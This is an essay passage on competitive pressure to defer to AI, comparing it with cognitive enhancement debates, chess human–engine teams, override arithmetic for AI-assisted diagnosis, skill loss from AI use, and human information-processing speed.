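The Nevada referee gives people someone to blame, and she may be friendly. She could one day lose her own job and need the same benefits, so she also meets the formal condition of role-reversibility. But if she only reads out the AI's answer, which would be cheating in chess, her sympathy for the claimant doesn't affect the ruling.

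## Cognitive enhancement as an arms race

A Nevada referee who would rather spend three hours on a claim than five minutes will struggle to do so when the referee at the next desk clears twelve an hour, even if nobody orders her to hurry. Philosophers have argued for decades about similar pressure in cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, implants, gene editing or other tools to raise a healthy person's mental abilities. Some see it as a collective-action problem, in which people who each choose sensibly end up with a result they would all have preferred to avoid. If they are right, everyone's agreement to each step doesn't show that anyone wanted the outcome.

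Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, imagines asking a person whether she would adopt an enhancement that she could never update, and whether she would prefer that it not be available to anyone. She can consistently answer yes to both, because refusing it alone would leave her behind, while a ban would hold everyone back equally. Sparrow concludes that people have to decide together which of these two choices matters more to them, and that it isn't enough to say they should be "free to choose".

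### A bonus for two analysts

The pressure is strongest when people compete for positional goods, which they want partly because others can't have them. An Armani suit is one example. The economist Fred Hirsch, who popularized the term in the 1970s, observed that when everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Robert Frank, another economist, later compared such contests to arms races.

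*Enhancement and Equality* (Bognar 2012) uses height as its main example. Taller people earn more on average, so parents who bought a therapy to make their child taller would give her an advantage. If all parents bought it, the children would be taller but none would gain an advantage, and the parents would have wasted their money. Yet no parent could safely stop buying it, because their child would then fall behind. The poorest parents would lose most, since they would miss the money more.

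Deferral to AI can work the same way. Suppose two analysts at a bank, Nina and Ruth, compete for a yearly bonus of $20,000, which goes to whoever writes more reports. If they tie, they split it. Both enjoy working out what they think of a company, and each would pay $6,000 a year to keep doing it. An analyst who leaves that thinking to her AI system writes more reports, but the bank already has as many as it can use, so the extra ones earn it nothing. The table shows what the year is worth to each of them, with Nina's figure first.

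| | Ruth keeps thinking | Ruth defers |
|---|---|---|
| Nina keeps thinking | $10,000, $10,000 | $0, $14,000 |
| Nina defers | $14,000, $0 | $4,000, $4,000 |

Nina and Ruth face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is $4,000 better off if she defers, whatever the other does. So they both defer, tie again, and each lose $6,000 worth of work they liked.

Changing one number can remove it. Suppose instead that the bank can use the extra reports, and each analyst's deferral brings in another $8,000, which the bank splits equally between the two analysts.

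| | Ruth keeps thinking | Ruth defers |
|---|---|---|
| Nina keeps thinking | $10,000, $10,000 | $4,000, $18,000 |
| Nina defers | $18,000, $4,000 | $12,000, $12,000 |

Both analysts still defer, but each is now $2,000 better off than if neither had. Let *B* be the bonus, *v* the value of the thinking an analyst gives up, and *g* the extra output from one analyst's deferral. The analysts face a dilemma when *g* is smaller than *v* but *B*/2 + *g*/2 is larger than *v*. Raising the bonus strengthens the incentive to defer without making deferral more useful. If the extra reports are worthless, for example, any bonus above $12,000 still makes both analysts defer.

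The dispute about enhancement is mostly about the size of *g*. Critics think people will mainly use enhancements to win things from one another, while defenders think enhanced people will produce more for everyone. Nina and Ruth both stop thinking about companies whatever the size of *g*, which only affects whether they will regret it. Anyone who wants brains to keep working for their own sake therefore needs a further argument, because the collective-action argument gives no reason to object to the outcome in the second table.

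The tables also assume that the analysts feel the same about their work. If Ruth finds it a chore, she loses nothing by deferring and has no reason to join a pact against deferring. Sparrow accepts that people's attitudes may conflict, but he thinks a majority could still be justified in restricting everyone. He also thinks large majorities will often support restrictions because the restrictions make them better off. This is more plausible for a height therapy that leaves everyone poorer than for an AI system that does work half the office hates.

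### Races that only some people join

Bognar also describes a case in which only part of the population enhances. In this model, if neither of two people enhances, each gets ½. If only one does, she gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the social cost of widespread enhancement, such as a loss of solidarity. A negative *c* means enhancement benefits society overall.

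| Social cost *c* | Each gets if both enhance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | Everyone enhances and gains |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Everyone enhances and loses |
| 2 | −0.5 | Half the population enhances |
| 4 | −1.5 | A quarter of the population enhances |

Once *c* is above 1, a person whose rival enhances does better to refrain, so the share of people who enhance settles at 1/*c*.

Deferral could have this kind of disadvantage if everyone's AI system made the same mistakes. For example, many investors might defer to the same model, buy the same shares and then all try to sell them on the same day. The more investors do this, the more an investor gains by thinking for herself. Competition would then leave both kinds of investor in business, and deferring a little more would no longer bring in more resources, contrary to the advantage premise. But if investors could choose among many good AI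 systems that disagreed with one another, someone who thought for herself would lose this advantage.

In the half-enhanced society that results when *c* is 2, people get ¼ each on average, half of what they would have had if nobody had enhanced. Bognar expects those who enhance to be the already privileged, since they are better able to avoid the harms.

### What other people gain

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) argue in *Cognitive Enhancement* that most mental abilities are more than positional goods, though they agree that enhancement would be a waste of time and money if it provided only those. A good memory is useful and pleasant to have even if everybody else has one, and a person with a better mind may solve problems that affect other people. The bioethicist Allen Buchanan similarly expects some enhancements, especially the ones most likely to spread, to make people more productive. Society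 could then lose a lot by going without them, and the state might want to promote them as it promotes education.

The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012) quotes Buchanan's comparison with literacy. The only person who could read would have some advantages, but her world would be much poorer than ours, where billions can read. Economists call this a network effect, meaning a thing becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

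Bognar agrees with Buchanan that such effects are possible but thinks they don't settle the matter. Competition for rank may do more harm than the network effects do good, and nobody can know which will be larger for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Sparrow adds that network effects can hurt people, because a technology may become useless when everyone else moves to a newer one. A woman who answers her own letters manages well while other people do the same, but she is worse off if the companies she deals with all switch to AI agents that require a reply within a second.

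Data on pay don't show which side is right. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that one extra IQ point raises a man's income by 2.1% and a woman's by 3.6%. Clever people might earn more because they produce more, or because they beat others to the best jobs, and the estimate would look the same either way. To tell the difference, one would have to see whether a country gets richer when everyone in it gains a point. Bostrom and Sandberg also mention economic models of lead in drinking water, which predict significant losses if IQ falls by even a few points. But any model that adds up individual differences in pay will count some of the pay people lose by falling behind others as lost output.

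Only half of the defenders' reply applies to deferral. A person who defers doesn't acquire a better memory or a more creative mind, so she gets none of those benefits. If anything, her own memory gets less practice. But the benefits to other people could be much larger than those of any drug. A chemist who lets an AI system design a treatment may miss the work, but patients gain far more than she loses, so *g* is very large. It is close to zero when two lawyers have their AI systems write each other longer and longer letters about the same dispute.

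### Upgrades that age

Sparrow worries mainly about what happens to people after they have been enhanced. He assumes that enhancements will improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that an enhancement looks clunky after five years and embarrassingly out of date after ten. This doesn't matter much if people can replace it, as they could an exoskeleton. But parents can select a child's embryo only once. Surgery can leave scars or damage nerves that a later device would need, and some implants may work well only if the brain learns to use them in early childhood, as with cochlear implants for children born deaf.

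People with enhancements of this kind would spend most of their lives competing with younger people who had better ones. At present, a person is near her peak relative to others for perhaps 20 or 30 years. Sparrow thinks this could shrink to two or three years in her early twenties, when she would have to work furiously to prepare for the decline. Even if she had wanted the enhancement for its own sake, she would still have to compete with those younger people for jobs. Giving every citizen a free enhancement wouldn't solve the problem either, because the state would have to replace everyone's enhancement every few years.

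Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, applies the argument to gene editing. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that the argument rests on speculation about rapid progress. Sparrow answers that gene editing is nowhere near good enough to enhance people today, so anyone who thinks the debate is worth having must expect rapid progress too. That seems a fair reply to enthusiasts, though not to someone who expects gene editing to improve slowly. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that supporters of enhancement need to deal with obsolescence, but doesn't think obsolescence is a decisive reason to reject enhancement altogether.

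Rapid progress is less speculative for AI, where companies release better models every few months. Yet this doesn't produce the gap between generations that Sparrow fears, because a sixty-year-old and a twenty-year-old can both switch to a new model the day it comes out, if they can afford it. The gap could instead open in the hardware that connects them to it. Someone who gets an implant in 2035 might still be using it to reach the AI of 2050, while her younger colleague has a much better connection.

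A merged person's brain also becomes more outdated with each improvement in AI, since she can't replace it. But this happens to people of all ages at once, so it favours those who defer more to AI, not those born later.

Sparrow also describes an enhancement that leaves a person worse off than if she had never had it. Someone with an implant that connects her directly to the internet never learns to read. When the manufacturer goes out of business, she can't get batteries and is left illiterate. An analyst who has always deferred to her AI would be in a similar position if the provider closed or raised its price tenfold. The $6,000 in the tables is what she would pay for the pleasure of thinking about companies, and doesn't include the value to her of being able to do so if she has to.

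### When falling behind makes a choice unfree

Nina's bank never told her to defer, and she could have refused, but she would have lost the bonus. Ethicists call this pressure indirect coercion, which arises because people who refuse an enhancement fall behind. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that even an entirely voluntary enhancement may be hard to avoid. If passengers prefer airlines whose pilots take drugs to stay alert, pilots who refuse the drugs may eventually be unable to get hired.

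Bostrom and Sandberg compare the pressure to use cognitive enhancement with the pressure to learn to read, which is much stronger. Governments force children to go to school, and an adult who can't read is shut out of most jobs. Learning to read even changes how the brain processes language. Hardly anyone objects to this, so a heavy penalty for refusing can't by itself make pressure wrong. Ordinary rivalry can't either, since a runner who trains harder forces her rivals to train harder, and nobody accuses her of coercing them.

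The benefit people get from giving in to the pressure seems to matter more. A child who learns to read gains a great deal even though all her classmates can read as well. A phone is a more mixed case. A person without one may be unable to log in to her bank or prove she has a train ticket, and carrying one takes away some of her privacy and peace. But it gives her maps and a way to call her sister, and she can leave it in a drawer on Sundays. A student who takes a stimulant because the rest of her class does may sleep badly and gain nothing beyond getting her old rank back.

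Pressure looks most like coercion when a person who refuses would lose her livelihood and one who gives in would merely keep it. By this test Nina isn't coerced in either table, because she can live without a bonus. If the bank dismissed whichever analyst wrote fewer reports, the first table would come close to coercion, but the second would be more like the pressure to become literate. The test also depends on how much a person minds giving in, because someone who takes pride in her judgement gives up more by deferring than someone who never wanted to make the decision.

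Appel's *When the boss turns pusher* (2008) argues that employers and insurers might discriminate against people who choose not to enhance themselves, and proposes a law against this, modeled on a US bill against genetic discrimination. The law would still allow people to enhance themselves.

A law of this kind would protect an analyst whose manager told her to defer or leave, just as it would protect one told to take a pill. It would be much less useful against the bonus, because the bank rewards whoever writes more reports and can truthfully say it doesn't care how she does it. An employer can ignore genes and still judge people by their work, but enhancement and deferral change the work itself, so a law against rewarding their effects would have to stop employers from rewarding good results.

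Consent is harder to judge for soldiers, because the person who asks for it can also give them orders. Suppose a pilot may refuse an alertness drug, but her commander may then ground her for the mission. Nobody could tell from her signature on the consent form whether she wanted the drug. But she may have a better reason than Nina to accept, since a pilot who falls asleep can kill her crew. Protecting the crew may justify the strong pressure on her, but it doesn't make her choice any freer.

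### Small gains and large prizes

Stimulants allow a partial test of these arguments, because healthy people already take them to study or work. By 2009, according to Bostrom and Sandberg, it was "not uncommon" on some campuses for students to take Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, before exams. This is imprecise, and it doesn't show how many students took the drug because they thought their classmates were taking it. Only those students would be examples of indirect coercion.

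The benefits looked modest in *Smart Policy*, where Bostrom and Roache (2009) report that drugs and other biomedical methods typically improved scores on a laboratory test by 10 to 20%. Mnemonic tricks could improve a narrow skill, such as memorising a particular kind of list, by more than 1,000%, though drugs tend to have broader effects. It wasn't clear how far the laboratory gains carried over to real work, or how long they lasted. A drug might also improve performance on the tested tasks while making people slightly worse at unmeasured ones. These figures are old, but Bostrom and Roache want more public funding for enhancement research, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

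A student who uses a stimulant to stay up all night may also remember less of what she read, because the brain consolidates memories during sleep. Bostrom and Roache note that stimulants can improve the performance of sleep-deprived people, but that it is unclear whether long-term use would let anyone get more work done.

Small benefits can still create strong pressure, because the size of a prize often doesn't depend on the margin of victory. Nina gets the whole $20,000 whether she beats Ruth by one report or by a hundred. If two students are equally good and only one can have a scholarship, a 2% improvement is enough to decide who gets it. The improvement may not even have to be real, since a student who wrongly believes that her rival's pills work has as much reason to take them as one who is right.

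For students who compete for a fixed number of places, stimulants therefore fit the first table better than the second. Taking them may give each student a small advantage over the others, but the class as a whole learns hardly any more, and may learn less. The same drug may fit the second table when a surgeon takes it to operate safely at four in the morning. If it makes her less likely to cut the wrong artery, her patient benefits however many other surgeons take it.

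### Pills and deferral

The incentives to defer to AI are much like the incentives to take stimulants. A person may do either mainly because she expects her rivals to, and in both cases a small advantage can win a large prize. People can also be glad to do either, and it is hard for others to tell whether someone is glad or afraid of falling behind.

Stimulants and deference to AI have opposite effects on the brain's work, though. A student who takes a stimulant to write a good essay still thinks of the argument herself. If the drug works, her brain does more than it would have otherwise, so her biological share stays the same or rises. An analyst who defers gets her report from a system that may have been able to produce it without her. If everyone took stimulants, people might be tired and unhappy, but the drugs would not make anyone vestigial.

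A race between stimulant users also has a limit, since a person can't go without sleep for ever. Once everyone takes the most effective safe dose, nobody can get further ahead until someone invents a better drug. Deferral has no such limit as long as each new model makes it profitable to hand over a little more. The analysts therefore face the same choice every year about a different part of the job. Nina might be happy to give up the spreadsheets one year and the phone calls to companies the next, without ever agreeing to give up her judgement.

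Deferring selectively can still strengthen the brain's work. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of calculators, which many schools ban while children learn arithmetic and allow once they move on to more advanced mathematics. Nina could use her AI system this way, like the lawyer who hands over document review and thinks harder about strategy. But the bonus gives her no reason to, because she would write no more reports than if she left the thinking to the AI.

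Stopping is also harder after years of deferring to the AI part than after using stimulants. A student who gives up stimulants after her exams may need a few nights' sleep, but she can still read and argue. An analyst who has deferred for ten years may have to relearn her job while competing with people who still defer.

A urine test could show whether Nina and Ruth had kept an agreement to stop taking stimulants. But they would have to take each other's word that they had kept an agreement to think for themselves, because their reports could look the same either way.

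## What people still add to stronger AI systems

Nina and Ruth's bank would care whether they kept such an agreement only if their thinking made the reports better. It plausibly does while their AI system is the weaker analyst. Once the system is a better analyst than either of them, they can improve its work only by changing or adding to it, and any change may make the report worse.

### When an override helps

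Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 scans for tumours and gets 95% of them right. A doctor then overrides 100 of its results. She corrects 30 of the system's 50 errors but also changes 70 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 91%.

Her judgment is much better than chance, since 100 results picked at random would have included about five errors and she found six times as many. But when the answer is yes or no, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so she helps only if more than half of her overrides correct errors. With more than two possible answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another, and she helps if she corrects more answers than she spoils.

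| AI accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | How much better than chance she must be to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 5 times |
| 95% | 50 | 10 times |
| 99% | 10 | 50 times |
| 99.9% | 1 | 500 times |

At 99% accuracy, a hundred overrides must do harm, because there are only ten errors. Even if she found all ten, the other 90 overrides would change right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy would again be 91%. To improve accuracy, she would have to override fewer than 20 results.

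This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor who overrides only the system's all-clears helps as long as more than one in eleven of her overrides is right. The investor who changed five trades and added $40,000 may have made three of them worse and gained more than enough on the other two to make up for it.

A person also does much better when she knows something the system doesn't. If a patient mentions an old operation that isn't in his records, his doctor may recognise a shadow on the scan as a scar. She can get this right without being better than the AI at reading scans. Her advantage lasts until someone updates the records or the AI itself asks the patient.

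### Amateurs, grandmasters and a 32-processor machine

Chess offers an unusually long record of people working with machines that could beat them. In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a single player uses a chess program, or engine, to extend his own analysis (*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, 2026). That June in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov both played with the program Fritz 5 and drew their match 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of the format. Kasparov later recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to prove that, but we would expect a closer match if the engine calculated tactics for both players.

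Freestyle chess allowed any combination of people and computers. The first big online tournament took place in 2005, with a first prize of $10,000. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two of the favourites, Hydra machines with 16 and 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament by beating a grandmaster team 2.5–1.5 in the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Four days before that report, with four teams left, the organisers' website had concluded that the strongest chess player was a grandmaster with a computer. Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary computers and four engines. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. People suspected that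 Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines could matter more than skill at chess. On this reading, the amateurs contributed judgement about which engine to trust in which position. The final alone is weak evidence, since a single win decided it, and the team's later record is more informative. The team finished only 54th of 112 in the main stage of the sixth tournament in June 2007, but on the rating list published that July, after 65 games, it was still ahead of two grandmasters who also had computers.

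By then, chess engines playing alone were catching up with humans who used engines. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half the entrants in the main stage let their engines play automatically. An engine running alone on 32 processors, entered as Mission Control, came first with 6.5 points out of 8. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final had no human help with their moves, and none of the grandmasters qualified.

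The final, three weeks later, had the opposite result. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that the team of Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine that Mission Control used, won with 6 points out of 9. Teams of people and engines took the first five places, and Mission Control came sixth with 4 points. However, the fourth-placed team let its engine play alone in seven of its nine games, so human judgement during play contributed little to its result.

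Mission Control's first defeat shows what people could still add to an engine. Its opponents, a team called Flyingfatman, steered it into a sharp opening and then played a fairly new move that was not in its stored openings. The engine kept playing quickly although its king was in danger. A few moves later, Flyingfatman began an attack that depended on a sacrifice further ahead than the engine could search. Mission Control found the sacrifice two or three moves too late and resigned. Flyingfatman also used an engine to analyse the attack, but people decided what it should examine.

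Human–machine teams in freestyle chess were not far ahead of computers alone overall. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares about 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by computers alone. When it ranks all the performances by how often the moves matched those of Stockfish 4, a later engine, freestyle teams take 85 of the top 100 places. When it ranks them by average size of error, the teams take slightly fewer than half of the top 100.

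### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Freestyle tournaments continued for some years. In a two-month tournament in 2014, 30 experienced entrants played one another, and the English player Anson Williams and his helpers won by a point (Nickel, 2014, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*). People with engines have since competed mainly in correspondence chess, where the international federation allows engines and players have much more time to analyse.

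*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how little people can now add to AI in correspondence chess. Strong events regularly end without a win. Jon Edwards wrote the paper after winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

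Not long before, Edwards could still beat opponents by doing more research than they did. In one game he reached a position for which a specialist's opening book recommended a line that won a pawn. The engines of the time also rated the line highly, although it led to an ending that the other side could easily draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending instead. The win was too many moves away for the engines to calculate, but he understood why the ending was won. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with another new move, which a person had thought of and a computer had checked.

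Then engines based on neural networks arrived. In one game of the world championship final, Edwards spent dozens of moves rearranging his pieces to induce his opponent to advance pawns. He thought he could force the next advance, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn. Edwards thinks such long manoeuvres may be the main hope people have left.

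People may still add something even when the games end in draws. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, a player who slightly improves an almost perfect engine may find no mistakes by the opponent to exploit. But an improvement that never changes a result wouldn't help anyone compete.

### Finding the few moves that matter

A weaker partner's knowledge can remain useful even if nobody can tell when to use it. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) tested this in *Modeling the Centaur* with simulated chess teams. Each team paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned entirely by playing against itself. When they disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions.

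At first the two members were about equally strong. The table shows the share of available points that they and their teams won against the same opponent.

| Player or team | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 48–50% |
| Team managed by a program trained to spot which member to trust | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 80% |

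The strong engine would have won 94% of the points if it had played the games itself, but it was a mediocre manager. One explanation is that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when the weaker members had to. The trained manager had no access to the suggested moves. It learned from results which positions suited which player, and it did better. This fits Kasparov's explanation of the amateurs' success.

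Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with progressively stronger versions and raised the opponent's strength to match. Both realistic managers still improved on Leela alone with the first of these versions, but neither did with the two strongest. The oracle still made large gains, but it had an unfair advantage because it could simulate how both members and the opponent would continue the game. It used the weaker member's moves sparingly, which suggests that a few important decisions accounted for most of the gain.

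The doctor faces the same difficulty with scans. She may be right about four of the system's ten errors, and using her answers in those four cases would make the system more accurate. But if she disagrees with it in 60 cases and nobody can tell which four to accept, the best policy is to ignore all 60 disagreements. Despite what she knows, her biological share, measured by value, is then zero. A better way to tell when to trust her would raise that share, even if she learned nothing new. The simulation can't show how often this is possible with people, because Maia only imitates human moves and doesn't look ahead or explain itself as a person would.

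### How long a cyborg period lasts

The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider expected something like the chess story to happen to thinking in general. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he hoped to couple brains and computers so tightly that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", but expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together for a fairly long time before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

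He had a practical reason to expect gains. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had plotted a graph, he could see the answer at once. If a machine had done all of that preparation, he could have spent his whole day on the other 15% and done nearly seven times as much of it. He would have done a smaller share of the partnership's work, but more of the work his brain was good at.

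Licklider wanted people to set the goals and judge the results, "at least in the early years". He also wanted them to handle very unlikely situations, which together are common enough to matter. He distinguished this partnership from semi-automatic systems, in which people mainly do what engineers have failed to automate and are there "more to help than to be helped".

In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) divide the history of each field into stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI working together beat either alone. In the AI period, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". In 2023 they put chess in the AI period and visual art, programming and trading arguably in the cyborg period, while running a company was still in the human period. They accept that some fields may never reach the AI period and others may skip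 the cyborg period.

One commenter objects that a person with an engine can't be worse than the engine alone, because she can always play the move it suggests. That is true, but a person who always does this adds nothing. Another comment proposes a better test for competition by asking how to divide $1,000 between people and AI. The AI period begins when all of it should go to AI, because moving even a dollar to people would make the result worse. By this test, a person can improve every game a little and still not be worth hiring, if spending the same money on extra hardware would improve it more.

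Chess had a long cyborg period. Ten years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, teams that included people still beat a machine with 32 processors, and twenty years after the match, Edwards was still finding moves that engines had missed. So we can't assume in the selection argument that people become useless as soon as AI beats them. But chess is an uncertain guide to how long people will stay useful in other fields. Doctors and advisers may stay useful for longer because they can have private information, while chess players both see the whole board. On the other hand, chess engines improved for two decades on fairly modest budgets. Companies now spend far more on AI, so a cyborg period could end before people have learned how to work in it.

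### Teams in experiments and at work

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on human–AI teams from many other fields. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. They beat that standard when the person was the stronger partner but fell short of it when the AI was stronger. Teams did usually beat people working without AI, so a study that makes only that comparison will make the team look successful even when the AI would have done better alone.

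The kind of work also mattered. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of the field, Tong (2026) reports that teams of people and AI tend to do worse than AI alone at judgements and decisions, but gain from working together when they create content or formulate problems. The override rule helps explain the difference. When a decision has a fixed set of answers, a person who disagrees with an AI system that has better judgement is usually wrong. When she writes a report with the system, she can use its paragraph on tax and write the one about her client herself, so the report combines what each does better.

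The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined predate most of today's AI systems, so they serve as a baseline. A stronger AI makes fewer mistakes, which makes it harder for people to help by overriding it, but it may also be better at explaining its answers or indicating uncertainty. A later medical trial was consistent with the average result of those experiments. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult questions about managing patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 did better than those with only conventional resources, but not detectably better than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the cases were written descriptions, so the doctors couldn't learn anything by looking at the patient.

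The companies that build AI still use people for research. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", it added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported at the time that people had intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from rescuing an experiment to answering a small question, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without one. But it suggests that these agents were not yet reliable enough to work a full day unsupervised.

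Setting priorities is a different kind of contribution. If a research director picks one project and an AI system would have picked another, there may be no known correct answer to check against, and it could take years to find out who was right. OpenAI may keep people in charge of priorities because they choose better, or because it wants them to decide regardless of the effect on results. Evidence that the AI chose better would undermine only the first reason.

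### How disuse weakens the human part

To override an AI well, a person has to be good at the work she is checking, and she may stop practising it once the AI does most of it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for an early version of this effect in three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, some people solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar and others solved them alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more.

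The first experiment exaggerated the difference because of how it screened out people who couldn't do fractions. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The second experiment screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the other group 77%, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

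How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. But people chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for answers may already have been less interested in the task.

Fifteen minutes is too short to forget how to do fractions, but the people with AI had missed some practice. After a run of instant answers, the next problem may also have seemed not worth the effort, especially as their pay didn't depend on getting it right. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts for a day or builds up over years.

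Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied months of real colonoscopy work in Poland to see how often experienced doctors found precancerous growths without AI. The rate fell from about 28% before their clinics introduced an AI system to about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. If the doctors did lose skill, they probably also became less able to notice the system's mistakes.

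Relying on AI can also change what people know. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice while they classified images. The advice made individuals more accurate, but their answers became more alike, and they lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked. People need that knowledge to override the AI well, because someone who has learned to see images as the AI does will misclassify the same ones.

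AI can also teach people new things. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* describes a 2025 case in which people learned chess concepts that came from a machine and had no counterpart in human games. They could later use these concepts without the machine. But such lessons improve what people can do alone more than what they can add to the AI, which already has the concepts.

Disuse could make a person vestigial even if she had no rivals. In a hypothetical example, the only doctor on a remote island checks an AI system's readings of 1,000 scans a year, and the system's accuracy stays at 95%.

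| | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In practice | 28 | 12 | 96.6% |
| After years of little practice | 16 | 24 | 94.2% |
| If she defers | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |

While she regularly reads scans herself, her 40 overrides a year help her patients. As she gets less practice, she spots fewer of the AI's errors and raises more false alarms, until her patients are better off if she defers to it. She then gets no practice at all. She no longer adds anything to the AI's readings, even though the AI hasn't improved and nobody has competed with her, and the merged mind is less accurate than it was at the start.

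Competition might have prevented this. A second clinic whose doctor kept her skills would be right 96.6% of the time, and patients who knew that would go there. Even if she read 100 of the 1,000 scans without help to stay in practice, and got only 90% of those right, her overall accuracy would be 95.9%, still higher than if she deferred to the AI. The selection argument would then imply that competition favours the doctor who does more of the thinking.

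But practising on real patients stops being worthwhile as the AI improves. At 99.5% accuracy, the system makes five errors in 1,000 scans. A doctor who read 100 of those scans alone at 90% accuracy would make ten errors, so her clinic would do worse than one that always deferred to the AI, even if she caught all the system's errors in the other 900. She could instead practise on old scans with known outcomes, as pilots do in simulators. This would put no patient at risk, but it would take hours of her week and could prevent only some of the errors the system still makes in 0.5% of scans.

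## Whether the brain or its connection sets the limit

A doctor who keeps her skills may still be too slow, and a better interface would help only if the delay comes from her connection to the AI rather than from her brain. Musk blames the connection and speaks of a "bandwidth problem". The Caltech neuroscientists who made the estimate of 10 bits per second think the brain is the slow part.

### Ten bits a second

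*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates human throughput, the rate at which a person turns information into chosen actions. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits pick out one possibility from 1,024. In Twenty Questions, a guesser who usually wins has found one thing among about a million, or 20 bits. The other player took a few seconds to think of it, so their throughput was 10 bits per second or less.

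An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. Each character carries about one bit, because English is predictable. After "happy birthda", for example, the next letter is almost certain. She therefore types at about 10 bits per second. Her speed depends on this predictability, and she slows down sharply when typing random letters.

What counts as information depends on the task. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the typed text, so Zheng and Meister treat it as noise. Without a task, the information rate would mean little, since anyone could find more bits in a person's movements by measuring them more finely.

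They find similar rates in very different activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The Rubik's Cube is the most useful case because it separates taking information in from acting on it. In one contest, players study the cube and then solve it blindfolded. A recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds and solved it in about seven more. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits per second. If the speed of his hands were the limit, he should have spent far less time looking than turning. He did have to memorise the cube as well as see it, but a merged person also has to remember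 information from her AI part long enough to use it.

The senses are much faster. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. People take in roughly a hundred million times more information than they use to choose their actions, and Zheng and Meister don't know why the brain needs billions of neurons to use so little of it.

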